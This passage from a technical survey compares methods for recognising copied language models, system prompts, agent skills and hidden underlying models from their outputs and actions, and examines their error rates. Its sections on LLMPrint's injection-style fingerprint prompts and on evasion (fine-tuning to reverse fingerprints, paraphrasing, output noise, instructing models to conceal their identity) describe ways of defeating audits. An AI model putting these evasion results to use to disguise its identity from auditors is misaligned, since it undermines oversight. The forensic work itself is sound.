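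Precision falls as the tester collects more data, because a larger sample makes smaller differences significant. With 1,000 prompts, a lead of about 4 percentage points over the closest control is significant, and with 3,000 prompts about 2 points is enough. Unrelated models can easily differ by 2 points in how much they resemble a suspect, for instance because of similar training data. These differences are real but have nothing to do with copying.

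The choice of controls had a much larger effect. Nikolić and colleagues normally used every pretrained model in the benchmark as a control. When they drew only four at random, precision dropped to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B. Bench-B contains specialised models, such as those for medicine or code, and four random controls will often include nothing comparable. A coding model then looks like the child of whichever other coding model is on the list. Using a control that descends from the alleged parent causes the opposite error, in which the test misses a real fork because the control also resembles the parent. Good controls for the insurance company would be other models adapted to insurance claims, but it may not find many.

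When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. This test resembles the insurance company's situation, except that its false accusations were random. The researchers picked one wrong parent at random for each derivative in Bench-A, so the method made an error only if it chose exactly that model. A company that accuses a rival does so because the two products already seem alike, so its false accusations would be harder to reject than random ones.

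A tester can use fewer queries by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each prompt and kept the one that divided the models most. This let them reach about the same accuracy with 500 prompts as with 3,000. However, prompts chosen this way are no longer independent draws, so the formal 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### LLMPrint

An owner can also construct divisive prompts instead of searching for them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called LLMPrint. Each prompt starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and continues with 20 tokens that usually look like gibberish. An optimisation algorithm adjusts these tokens until the owner's model is slightly more likely to begin its answer with one word of a pair, such as "cat", than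 with the other, such as "dog".

The optimisation has two goals. The preference should be narrow, because an unrelated model is then unlikely to share it except by chance. And both words should be far more likely than any third word, so that fine-tuning doesn't push them out of contention. The finished fingerprint consists of 300 such preferences. The tester counts how many of them the suspect shares and compares the result with a threshold

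$$\tau = \bar{A} + 1.64\,s$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the same score among 13 unrelated control models.

The owner needs the weights of its own model to run the optimisation. The tester needs only the text of the suspect's answers, but has to send each prompt about 100 times to find out which word is more common. Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and then one query per prompt is enough. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on 463 post-trained derivatives (models trained further after release) and 230 quantised ones, from five base models. The table gives the share of derivatives that LLMPrint recognised.

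| Base model | Post-trained, with probabilities | Post-trained, text only | Quantised, with probabilities | Quantised, text only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 96.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

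The false positive rate was zero in most of these tests and never above 1.5%. LLMPrint also recognised 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3-8B with other models. On two larger base models, with 14 and 20 billion parameters, it used text alone to identify about nine in ten derivatives and flagged no unrelated models.

The results are impressive, but the unrelated models were easy to reject because they were derivatives of the experiment's other base models, mostly from different developers. The test therefore included few closely related models that were not forks. The threshold also looks fragile, because the false positive rate for Llama-3-8B rose to 9.3% when Hu and colleagues sent each prompt 200 times instead of 100. They attribute this to chance agreement, but extra samples should make each recorded preference more accurate, so the rise may also mean that 13 controls are too few to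 set a reliable threshold.

Hu and colleagues argue that the derivatives LLMPrint missed were mostly damaged models that no longer behaved like their parents. This fits Mistral-7B, whose missed derivatives scored about 20 percentage points below it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. It fits the DeepSeek model less well, since its missed derivatives scored only about 5 points lower than their parent.

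LLMPrint was also tested against attempts to hide forks of Llama-3-8B. When an attacker had the exact prompts and word pairs and trained the model to reverse its preferences, LLMPrint recognised none of the forks. It recognised 16.7% when the attacker knew the method, its settings and the opening instruction but had to guess the word pairs, and 96.7% when the attacker knew only the general idea. An owner would therefore have to keep the prompts secret, which gets harder with every suspect model that receives them.

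### ZeroPrint

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measure how a model's answer changes when the question changes slightly. Their argument for this starts from a single unit of a neural network, $Y = f(WX+K)$, where $X$ is the input and $W$ a weight. The function $f$ compresses its input, so the output $Y$ preserves only part of the information about $W$. In the rate of change,

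$$\frac{dY}{dX} = W f'(WX+K)$$

the weight also appears as a factor in its own right. Shao and colleagues prove that the rate of change carries more statistical information about $W$ than the output does. The proof covers one such unit, with a normally distributed input and a linear approximation, so for a whole language model it is a motivation rather than a guarantee.

Nobody can change a sentence by an infinitely small amount, so their method, ZeroPrint, approximates the rate of change by replacing words:

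1. Take two programming tasks and ask the model to complete the code. Even a model without chat training can do this.
2. Make four variants of each task by replacing three words with words of similar meaning.
3. Send each of the ten resulting questions 20 times, and average the embeddings of the answers.
4. For each variant $j$, record the change in the question's embedding, $\Delta x_j$, and the change in the answer's, $\Delta y_j$.
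5. Find the matrix $J$ that best predicts the second change from the first, with a penalty on large entries:

$$J = \arg\min_{J}\ \sum_{j}\left\|\Delta y_j - J\,\Delta x_j\right\|^2 + \lambda\left\|J\right\|_F^2$$

A model's fingerprint is the average of the two matrices, and the similarity of two models is the correlation between their fingerprints. The tester sends 200 queries to each model and needs only the text it returns.

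The embeddings have 768 numbers, so the fingerprint $J$ has 589,824 entries. ZeroPrint estimates each matrix from only four changes of wording, which is very little data for its size. In directions those changes don't cover, the penalty sets the predicted change to zero. Using 14 changes of wording per task instead of 4 raised ZeroPrint's AUC from 0.720 to 0.778 on LeaFBench, a benchmark with 149 model instances.

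Shao and colleagues also tested two ways to disguise a suspect model. One uses a small model to paraphrase each question before it reaches the suspect, and the other adds random noise to the suspect's output. The fingerprints of the disguised models still had correlations of 0.865 to 0.913 with the originals. But the researchers tried this on only two models, and a high correlation helps an owner only if unrelated models score clearly lower.

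### Stemma

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, turned the search for shared mistakes, like the two insurance agents' wrong filing deadline, into a systematic test. They gave the owner's model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with the options in four different orders, and kept a question only if it met three conditions:

- The model chose the same wrong option in more than half of the orders.
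- On average, it gave that option at least as high a probability as any other.
- An unrelated control model chose that option less than half the time.

They selected 40 of the remaining questions, preferring those on which the owner's model was most confident and the control was least likely to make the same mistake. The suspect answers these 40 in all four orders, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the error made by the owner's model. An answer that names no option counts as a mismatch. The owner needs token probabilities from its own model but only text from the suspect.

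Selecting the questions makes the test much more accurate. In a test on 56 public models, 40 random questions gave an AUC of 0.751. Using questions that the owner's model got wrong raised this to 0.844, the remaining filters raised it to 0.948, and the final ranking raised it to 0.967. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its own chat version on 32 of 40 random questions, and the same answer as Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues treat as unrelated, on 21. On selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

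The 56 models form seven groups of eight. Each group has a pretrained model, its official chat version and six other relatives, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised models. The models range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the groups are from the Qwen family, so some unrelated pairs share a developer and similar training. Zhang and colleagues used each group's pretrained model and chat version as references and compared each one with every other model, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. At a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma flagged 87.8% of the related ones.

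In a second test they kept the weights the same and changed the deployment. They ran each of the seven chat models with 11 different settings, including a safety prompt, a Stephen Hawking persona, instructions to reason step by step, and retrieved documents like those many commercial agents add to a question. Stemma found 93.5% of related pairs at the same 1% limit, so a new persona doesn't erase a model's mistakes. But the test didn't include a setting that stopped the model from answering off-topic questions. The rival's claims agent could well refuse to discuss astronomy, and every refusal would then count as evidence against a match.

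### Comparisons on the same models

The results so far come from different models and different unrelated pairs, so they don't show which method is best. Zhang and colleagues ran several methods on their own 770 pairs, including LLMmap, which recognises models by their answers to eight fixed questions. They ran the methods once with each model's usual input format and once with raw text. The usual format matters because a chat service wraps the user's message in extra markers and often adds a default prompt. The recall figures below are for a false positive rate of at most 1%.

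| Method | AUC, usual format | Recall, usual format | AUC, raw text | Recall, raw text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.965 | 89.8% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.652 | 4.1% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% | 0.807 | 13.3% |
| Token agreement | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.988 | 81.6% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% | 0.625 | 8.2% |

Token agreement, the measure that Nikolić and colleagues use, ranked pairs better than any other method on raw text but hardly better than guessing in the usual format. A pretrained model continues "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" with a noun, whereas a chat model may open with a remark to the user, so their first tokens may differ even if the models are close relatives. Zhang and colleagues scored plain agreement without control models, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the original test, but controls could hardly restore a signal that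 the format has removed.

LLMPrint's poor result is harder to explain. To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and 200 optimisation steps instead of 1,000. But Hu and colleagues recognised 91% of the post-trained Llama derivatives with 200 steps, and switching to raw text helped only a little. It will remain unclear which result is more typical until somebody runs the full version on the same model pairs.

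LeaFBench can be used to compare methods that have access only to a model's outputs with methods that have access to its weights. It covers seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters and many kinds of derivatives, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, as well as instances with different prompts or retrieved documents. Shao and colleagues tested five methods that need only the suspect model's text output, with at most 200 queries per model, and one that reads its internal activations. *SELF* (2025) reports results for methods that use the model's internals, two of which compare weights directly.

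| Method | What the tester sees of the suspect | Source of the result | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| HuRef-ICS | Weights | *SELF* | 0.987 | 88.8% |
| SELF | Weights | *SELF* | 0.986 | 97.9% |
| REEF | Internal activations | *SELF* | 0.878 | 62.7% |
| REEF | Internal activations | Shao and colleagues | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | Shao and colleagues | 0.720 | 36.6% |
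| TRAP | Text | Shao and colleagues | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Shao and colleagues | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| LLMmap | Text | Shao and colleagues | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | Text | Shao and colleagues | 0.581 | 28.2% |

TRAP optimises a prompt so that the owner's model replies with a particular string, and Model Equality Testing is the two-sample test that Gao and colleagues built to audit commercial endpoints. The two halves of the table use slightly different sets of models. *SELF* counts 65 instances where Shao and colleagues count 149, probably because a new prompt creates a new instance without changing the weights. The sets still seem comparable, because REEF has similar scores in both halves. A tester with the weights can find nearly all derivatives at a 1% false positive rate, but even the best of these methods missed more than 60% of them when using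 text alone.

Stemma might narrow that gap considerably, but neither comparison on LeaFBench included it. Stemma's own benchmark doesn't look easier than LeaFBench, at least for ZeroPrint, which scored 0.617 on Stemma's benchmark and 0.720 on LeaFBench. All of Stemma's figures come from its developers, and the figures depend on the owner having access to its own model's probabilities.

### From chosen pairs to a whole population

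None of the suspects in these experiments was a leading commercial model. The models had at most 4 billion parameters in the first study and at most 20 billion in the others. It isn't obvious how greater size would affect the results. Fine-tuning may change a large model's behaviour less, which would make forks easier to recognise, but capable models also make fewer mistakes, which would leave Stemma with less evidence.

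Most suspects were also ordinary uploads whose makers had no reason to hide anything. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. explicitly exclude operators who adapt their model to evade the test. Stemma's benchmark has no forks made only by distillation. Its "distilled" models are existing models that somebody trained further on a teacher's answers, and the benchmark groups each with the model that supplied its weights. If a rival trained another firm's model on the insurance company's answers, the benchmark would count the result as unrelated.

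The experimenters also chose which unrelated pairs to include, with at most a few hundred for each reference model. In the text-only test of post-trained models, LLMPrint flagged none of 373 models unrelated to Llama-3-8B. These models were not independent, since they all descended from the same four base models, but even 373 independent models could all go unflagged if the false positive rate were 0.8%. At that rate, comparing all 499,500 pairs in a population of 1,000 instances would produce about 4,000 false flags.

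Using these methods on every pair would also take a lot of work. LLMPrint and Stemma need a separate set of prompts for each reference, made by someone with inside access to it. If each of 1,000 instances served as a reference, every instance would have to answer about 160,000 of Stemma's questions, or 30 million of LLMPrint's prompts where only text is available. ZeroPrint and the random prompts of Nikolić and colleagues avoid this because every model answers the same questions, but these methods did badly once models ran in their usual format.

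The test requires a suspect to agree more with one candidate than with all others, so it can also fail when several copies are present. If the population contains the insurance company's agent and two nearly identical copies of it, each copy agrees about equally with the original and with the other copy. Neither candidate has a significant lead, so the test identifies no parent. A monitor would have to find groups of similar instances first, then work out which were copied from which.

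## Tests on copied prompts and agent configurations

Stemma would correctly find no match if the rival had copied only the insurance agent's prompt and run it on another company's model. To detect this kind of fork, the owner has to recognise the prompt's effect on the answers, whichever model produces them.

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Linghan Chen and colleagues tested whether a copied system prompt can be detected from a model's responses. They used one model from each of four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) and 250 questions from each of eight benchmarks, covering tasks such as medical exams, school maths and news summaries. For each benchmark they wrote an original prompt, a "clone" that paraphrases it, and an unrelated prompt that sets a different task in the same domain. Each model served as both the owner's model and the suspect's, giving 16 combinations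 per benchmark and 128 scenarios in all. With three answers per question and prompt, the experiment produced 288,000 responses.

### The controlled gap

The method compares averaged embeddings, as the DKPS does, but adds a baseline:

1. To register its agent, the owner sends each probe $k$ to it three times and averages the embeddings of the answers. This average is the response centroid, $\mu_k$, and the centroids for all probes form the reference.
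2. The owner runs an unrelated prompt from the same domain on the same probes, which gives the centroids $\mu_k^{u}$.
3. The owner sends the probes to the suspect and computes its centroids, $\mu_k^{*}$.
4. For each probe, the owner calculates the controlled gap

$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^{*}) - \cos(\mu_k,\mu_k^{u})$$

5. If the gap is above zero on more than half of the probes, the method declares the suspect a clone.

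The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Suppose the probe is a question about what a customer should send in after a hailstorm, and the rival's average answer has a cosine of 0.90 with the owner's. An agent that only sells policies might reach 0.82 on the same question, because it would also mention hail, cars and photographs. Only the 0.08 difference is evidence of a shared prompt.

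Some probes produce almost no gap because nearly any prompt leads to the same answer. Chen and colleagues therefore rank candidate probes by prompt sensitivity and keep those on which the original and the unrelated prompt give the least similar answers. The owner can do this without contacting the suspect. On held-out questions, this selection raised AUC by an average of 0.045 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.120 when they ran on different models.

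The paper supports the rule with a correlation of −0.516 between baseline similarity and the gap. This is weak support, because the gap is the clone's similarity minus the baseline. If the clone's similarity varied as much as the baseline but were uncorrelated with it, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of −0.71.

The rule could also make a suspect that copied nothing look like a copy. It selects probes on which one unrelated prompt scored low, partly by chance. Another unrelated prompt will tend to score higher on those probes, which produces a positive gap. An owner could avoid this by using one set of unrelated prompts to choose the probes and another to compute the baseline.

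### Results across models and tasks

Across seven of the benchmarks, the choice of prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variance in output similarity. The share was 42.9% for school maths, where a prompt can change how the model sets out its reasoning, but only 1.7% for MMLU, where many questions have one standard answer.

The table gives the average AUC over all eight benchmarks for each combination of models.

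| Owner's model | Suspect on Claude | Suspect on GPT | Suspect on DeepSeek | Suspect on Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 0.967 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| GPT | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.640 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.649 | 0.636 | 0.796 |

When both agents ran on the same model, the average was 0.876. When they ran on different models, it was 0.725, and the result depended more on the suspect's model, which the copyist chooses, than on the owner's model or the benchmark. A copy that ran on Claude was fairly easy to recognise whichever other model the owner used (0.845 on average), while one that ran on Qwen was much harder (0.665).

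In 11 of the 128 scenarios the AUC was 0.5 or lower, so the method did no better than guessing. Five of these failures occurred because the software silently loaded reading-comprehension passages instead of contracts, while the prompts still asked for contract analysis. Without the contract benchmark, 6 of 112 scenarios failed.

Three of the six involve SST-2, a benchmark on which the model says whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Answers are often shorter than 50 tokens, so they show little of the habits that a prompt creates, such as an order of steps or a type of caveat. The embedding can then depend more on whether the model replies with a bare label or a full sentence than on the prompt. With Claude as the owner's model, the AUC was 0.998 for clones on Claude but 0.239 for clones on GPT. A value that far below 0.5 means the clone usually resembled the original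 less than the unrelated prompt did.

The choice of baseline may explain this. In the published algorithm, the owner runs the unrelated prompt on its own model, so a difference in style between the owner's model and the clone's lowers the clone's similarity but not the baseline's. Running the unrelated prompt on several models would make the comparison fairer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reliable transfer between models requires answers longer than 50 tokens. That seems too strict, since clones of GPT's prompt on DeepSeek reached 0.991 on the same short task. The last three failures were on news summaries, where answers are longer. The researchers attribute these failures to a mismatch in style between particular models but don't specify the mismatch.

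Rewording a stolen prompt does little to hide the copying. In the test of complete rewrites, the AUC was at least 0.889 on all six benchmarks, though both agents ran on Claude. But changing the style of the answers can prevent detection on short, structured tasks, and Chen and colleagues advise against using the method on an adversary who knows about the detector.

### The missing false positive rate

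Chen and colleagues claim that 25 probes detect a clone with a probability above 0.999. Their calculation starts from the 78.6% of probes, across all scenarios, on which clones had a positive gap. If each of 25 independent probes has that chance of indicating a clone, at least 13 will do so in more than 99.9% of tests.

The figure is a recall, and it depends on the probes being independent and on 78.6% applying to every scenario. The paper calls independence an approximation because questions from one benchmark tend to succeed or fail together. As for the second assumption, suppose clones had a positive gap on 95% of probes in three quarters of scenarios and on 29% in the rest. The average would still be about 78.6%, but the majority vote would miss nearly every clone in the remaining quarter, so recall would be about 75%. The paper limits its claim to scenarios in which the method works,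 but an owner can't know in advance whether its own case is one of them.

The paper gives no false positive rate for the majority vote. Without one, the recall of 0.999 is of little use, because a rule that called every suspect a clone would have a recall of 1. The next table shows how often the vote would flag a suspect for different shares of probes with a positive gap, assuming the probes are independent.

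| Share of probes with a positive gap | Chance that 25 probes give a "clone" verdict |
|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 78.6% | 99.9% |

According to the paper, a suspect with an unrelated prompt should have an average gap of about zero. If positive and negative gaps are equally common, the vote flags half of all innocent suspects, however many probes are used. If more than half of the gaps count towards flagging, adding probes increases the share of innocent suspects flagged.

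A rival assistant whose prompt was written independently for the same task might well be above 50%. In the medical test, the original prompt describes an assistant that answers exam questions in a set format, from key findings through possible diagnoses to an answer. The clone has the same task and nearly the same format, while the unrelated prompt describes a designer of courses for medical students. None of the suspects had a prompt that somebody else had written independently for exam questions, though such a suspect's answers would probably be closer to the original's than the course designer's are. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method detects copying or only a shared task.

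The insurance company would face this problem, because its rival's agent would handle claims even if nobody had copied the prompt. As with the tests on weights, the company would need independent claims agents as controls, and a threshold that rarely flags them.

All-pairs monitoring would require 75,000 answers from every instance, assuming 1,000 references, 25 probes chosen separately for each reference, and three answers per probe. Chen and colleagues present the method only as a way to check someone the owner already has reason to suspect.

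### Matching ordinary conversations

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a method that does not need a registered reference. One model chats with many agents about everyday matters such as a hotel booking or a broken heater. A small language model called a cross-encoder then processes the agents' side of two conversations together and scores how likely it is that both come from the same agent. White and colleagues trained the cross-encoder on agents with 15 different prompts and tested it on agents with five other prompts.

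In every non-matching pair, the two agents ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts. With one conversation from each agent, the AUC was 0.768. The two-sample test by Gao and colleagues, which is normally given many answers to identical questions, reached only 0.604 here. At the cross-encoder's standard threshold, its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 39%. With 50 conversations per agent, the AUC rose to 0.943, and at one threshold the method found 76.1% of matching pairs while wrongly flagging 7.3% of non-matching pairs.

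An appendix also lists a threshold that finds 89.9% of matches while flagging 1% of non-matching pairs. The two results can't both be the best performance on the same data, because the search for a threshold with at most 10% false positives should have found the better one. If nearly all of the 499,500 pairs in a population of 1,000 instances are unrelated, one threshold would produce roughly 4,800 false flags and the other roughly 36,000.

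The five test prompts mostly set a tone, such as diplomatic, motivational or playful, so this experiment also lacks prompts written independently for the same job. A test on the public chat assistants of five airlines comes closer to comparing such prompts. White and colleagues held 50 conversations with each assistant, then removed airline names, destinations and the opening reply. The AUC was 0.927 when they combined many comparisons. Their other scores imply that the method recognised about 60% of pairs from the same airline and wrongly matched about 8% of pairs from different airlines.

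This is useful evidence about rivals that do the same work, but it covers only ten combinations of airlines. A pair from one airline also comes from a single deployment, with the same policies and documents, so it is easier to match than an agent and its copy at another company. Some labels may also be wrong, because White and colleagues couldn't see the prompts. If two airlines had bought their assistants from one supplier, the test would have counted a correct match as an error.

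White and colleagues define two agents as the same only if they share both a prompt and a model. The controlled tests included no matching pairs in which the same prompt ran on different models, so they don't show whether the cross-encoder would recognise the insurance agent's prompt on the rival's model.

### Copied agent skills

A rival can also copy an agent's other instructions, such as its skills. A skill is a package, usually built around a single text file, that gives an agent an extra ability such as editing spreadsheets. The file contains a short description, written instructions and often code. People share many skills publicly, so researchers can compare large collections of them, but they compare the text of the files and not the behaviour of the agents that use them.

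*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,470 skills from one registry. Its detector measures similarity separately for the description, the instructions and the code, because a copyist may rewrite only one of them. It combines these scores with the similarity of the full text and of the file's structure to estimate the probability that two skills are clones. It found 1.06 million similar pairs, which included 66.8% of the skills, and 95.3% of the pairs linked skills by different authors.

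Other methods and collections give very different shares of duplicates. *SkillCenter* (2026) reports that 11.5% of the skills in its library are near-duplicates of others, using a stricter measure based on shared five-word sequences. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, found that 46.3% of 40,285 listed skills shared a name with at least one other. They compared names because embeddings of the short descriptions did not reliably separate real duplicates from loosely related skills.

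The study by Zhu and colleagues is a rare example of comparison at the scale all-pairs monitoring would need. The skills it covers form 9.4 billion pairs. A quick comparison of the instructions ruled out almost half, and the full detector scored the remaining 5 billion. At the threshold used, precision was about 98% on a benchmark of 150 cloned and 150 unrelated pairs, which implies one or two false flags among the unrelated pairs. At that rate, 5 billion unrelated pairs would produce more than 30 million false flags, far more than the 1.06 million pairs the detector flagged in total.

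The false positive rate on the registry must therefore be much lower than on the benchmark, probably because most pairs in the registry have little in common, while two thirds of the benchmark's unrelated pairs come from the same category. But precision could still be poor. If the detector wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in 10,000, about half of its 1.06 million flags would be false. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that precision may differ in a collection where most pairs are unrelated.

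The analysis also groups the flagged pairs into clusters. If skill A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. The largest cluster contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, and they are unlikely to all descend from one original. A monitor that grouped deployed agents this way could link thousands of unrelated operators through a few chance resemblances.

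Zhu and colleagues warn that structural similarity does not prove derivation, and that their 1.06 million pairs may include skills whose authors arrived at similar solutions independently. Proving derivation requires other evidence, such as a recorded fork on GitHub or an explicit credit. In one confirmed case, someone had copied a security-testing skill and replaced its 26 blocks of code with links to other files. The code in the two files no longer matched at all, but the copy still named the original author. An owner can also prepare such evidence by hiding a mark in the prompt, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *PromptCOS*.

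A close match may lack the content an investigator is looking for. Zhu and colleagues traced 22 skills that installed password-stealing malware during a January 2026 attack on users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The detector linked these skills to others with scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but only three of the links led to another skill with the malware. Most of the linked skills contained only the legitimate instructions that the attackers had reused.

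## Recognising the model behind an agent from its actions

Most of the evidence so far has been text, but agents also open files, run searches, fill in forms and decide when a job is finished. These actions can help identify the underlying model.

Text becomes less reliable evidence once a model runs inside a harness. The harness adds instructions and earlier tool results to whatever the user sends, limits which tools the model can use, and may change the model's replies before anyone reads them. If the insurance company sends its rival's agent a carefully chosen question, it can't know exactly what the model behind the agent receives. But the harness still leaves the model many small choices. After editing a file, one model runs the tests, another reads the file again, and a third reports success without checking. When a command fails, a model can retry at once or look for the cause. Two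 models may produce the same corrected file and still differ in all these choices.

An observer has to see the agent's actions, but the insurance company sees only the messages that the rival's agent sends to customers. Researchers have therefore collected evidence from the computer an agent runs on, the websites it visits and the servers it attacks.

### Three pairs of coding tasks

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LIDAR for developers who pay for one model but suspect they are getting another. The coding agent runs on the developer's computer, while a remote service supplies the model. The developer controls the harness and can record every command, edit and test result.

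LIDAR gives the agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions.

| Probe | Job | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| Recover | Run the tests, fix a function that recognises even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run stops with a temporary error |
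| Resolve | Make a function convert usernames to lower case, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the function to keep capital letters |

In one round of Verify A, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the edited file before finishing. MiniMax M3 checked where else the code used the function, then ran the tests.

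To identify a model, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run all six tasks in fresh sessions. Together they form one sample.
2. Translate the harness's own event names into common actions, such as inspecting a file or running a test.
3. Convert the sample into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe particular tasks, for example whether the agent ran a check after its last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six tasks.
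4. Collect 15 samples from each known model in each harness as references.
5. Compute the distance from the new sample $x$ to each reference sample $i$ of model $c$:

$$d_{ci}^2 = (x-m_{ci})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-m_{ci})$$

6. Combine the distances into a score for each model and choose the model with the highest score:

$$s_c=\ln\left(\frac{\sum_i e^{-d_{ci}^2/(2t)}}{n_c}\right)$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of reference samples for model $c$, and $m_{ci}$ is a reference sample that the method has moved three quarters of the way towards that model's average. The constant $t$, which Wang and colleagues set to 4, controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the 272 numbers vary, separately and together, between samples from the same model, so that differences in numbers that vary less count for more. Suppose the number of test runs has a standard deviation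 of 1 between samples from one model, and the number of file reads has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two are uncorrelated, a difference of two test runs adds 4 to $d^2$, and a difference of one file read adds 25.

Wang and colleagues used three open-source harnesses to test 24 models from eight families, including current leaders such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They also ran three text-based methods through the same harnesses. The table gives the share of samples for which each method identified the right model among the 24.

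| Method | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIDAR | 91.4% | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| Model Equality Testing | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| ZeroPrint | 62.5% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| LLMmap | 44.6% | 56.7% | 56.1% |

The result for mini-swe-agent is the most convincing, because Wang and colleagues chose LIDAR's features and settings using the other two harnesses and didn't change them for this one. The text-based methods had slightly more queries per model than LIDAR, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their lower accuracy. They were still more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 4% of the time.

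Identifying a model requires combining evidence from many habits. In a typical correct identification, the most informative group of related features supplied only 10–12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to account for 80%. The conflict between instructions and tests was the most useful probe, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

LIDAR's accuracy changed little when the service told each model to conceal its identity. In this smaller test with six models, LIDAR still identified every sample in OpenCode, but its accuracy in mini-swe-agent fell from 97.2% to 91.7%. Wang and colleagues did not test a model that deliberately imitates another.

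### Models without a reference

The accuracy of 91–99% comes from a closed-set test, in which every sample belongs to one of the known models. Open-set identification is harder because the right answer may be "none of these".

For the open-set test, Wang and colleagues registered 16 of the 24 models as references, two from each family. They used four others to train a detector for unfamiliar models and kept the last four for the final test. The last four came from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM families, so each shared a family with two of the registered models.

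| Harness | Registered models correctly named and accepted | Unregistered models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenHands | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a detector names registered models correctly and how often it rejects unregistered ones. A detector that rejected everything would score 50%, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the closed-set figures. A more informative result is that LIDAR named 71–76% of registered samples correctly, down from 91–99%, even though it had fewer names to choose from. Many of the additional errors were genuine matches that it rejected.

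The error rates for unregistered models are uncertain because the test used only four such models, with 15 samples from each. The rates for OpenCode and OpenHands correspond to 9 and 7 wrong acceptances out of 60, and one unusual model could have caused most of them. LLMmap did far worse, accepting 90–100% of the unregistered samples, although its detector had no unfamiliar models to train on.

Someone looking for forks will nearly always face the open-set problem, because a fork is rarely on a list of known models, though its parent may well be. If fine-tuning has changed the fork's behaviour, the detector may reject it as unfamiliar, and the owner will miss it. If the owner loosens the threshold, the detector will also accept more models that resemble the parent for legitimate reasons, such as the developer's own next version. A stricter detector wrongly rejects more samples from known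 models. When Wang and colleagues divided their calibration data differently, wrong acceptances fell to 2.5%, but the share of registered samples correctly accepted fell to 58.8%.

A threshold would work well if forks acted more like their parents than sibling models do. That seems likely for lightly fine-tuned forks, but LIDAR's experiments included no known forks. The false acceptance rate counts a match with any of the 16 registered models, but an owner would need to know how often an unrelated model or a legitimate sibling is identified as the owner's model.

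### How much the harness changes

LIDAR needs separate references for each harness because the same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) measured this difference with a tool called ProcGrep. The data were 278 to 499 public records from each of ten coding agents working on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

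ProcGrep turns each record into a sequence of actions and merges actions that often occur together into longer procedures. It then compares how often two agents use each item in this vocabulary. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two agents' distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JSD}(p_a,p_b)=H\left(\frac{p_a+p_b}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_a)+H(p_b)}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its behaviour over the possible actions. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for agents that have no actions in common. Suppose agent A spends half its actions reading files and half editing, while agent B spends half reading and half testing. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, and their combined distribution has 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5.

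| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---:|
| A distilled student and its teacher | 0.250 |
| Models from one family but different generations | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

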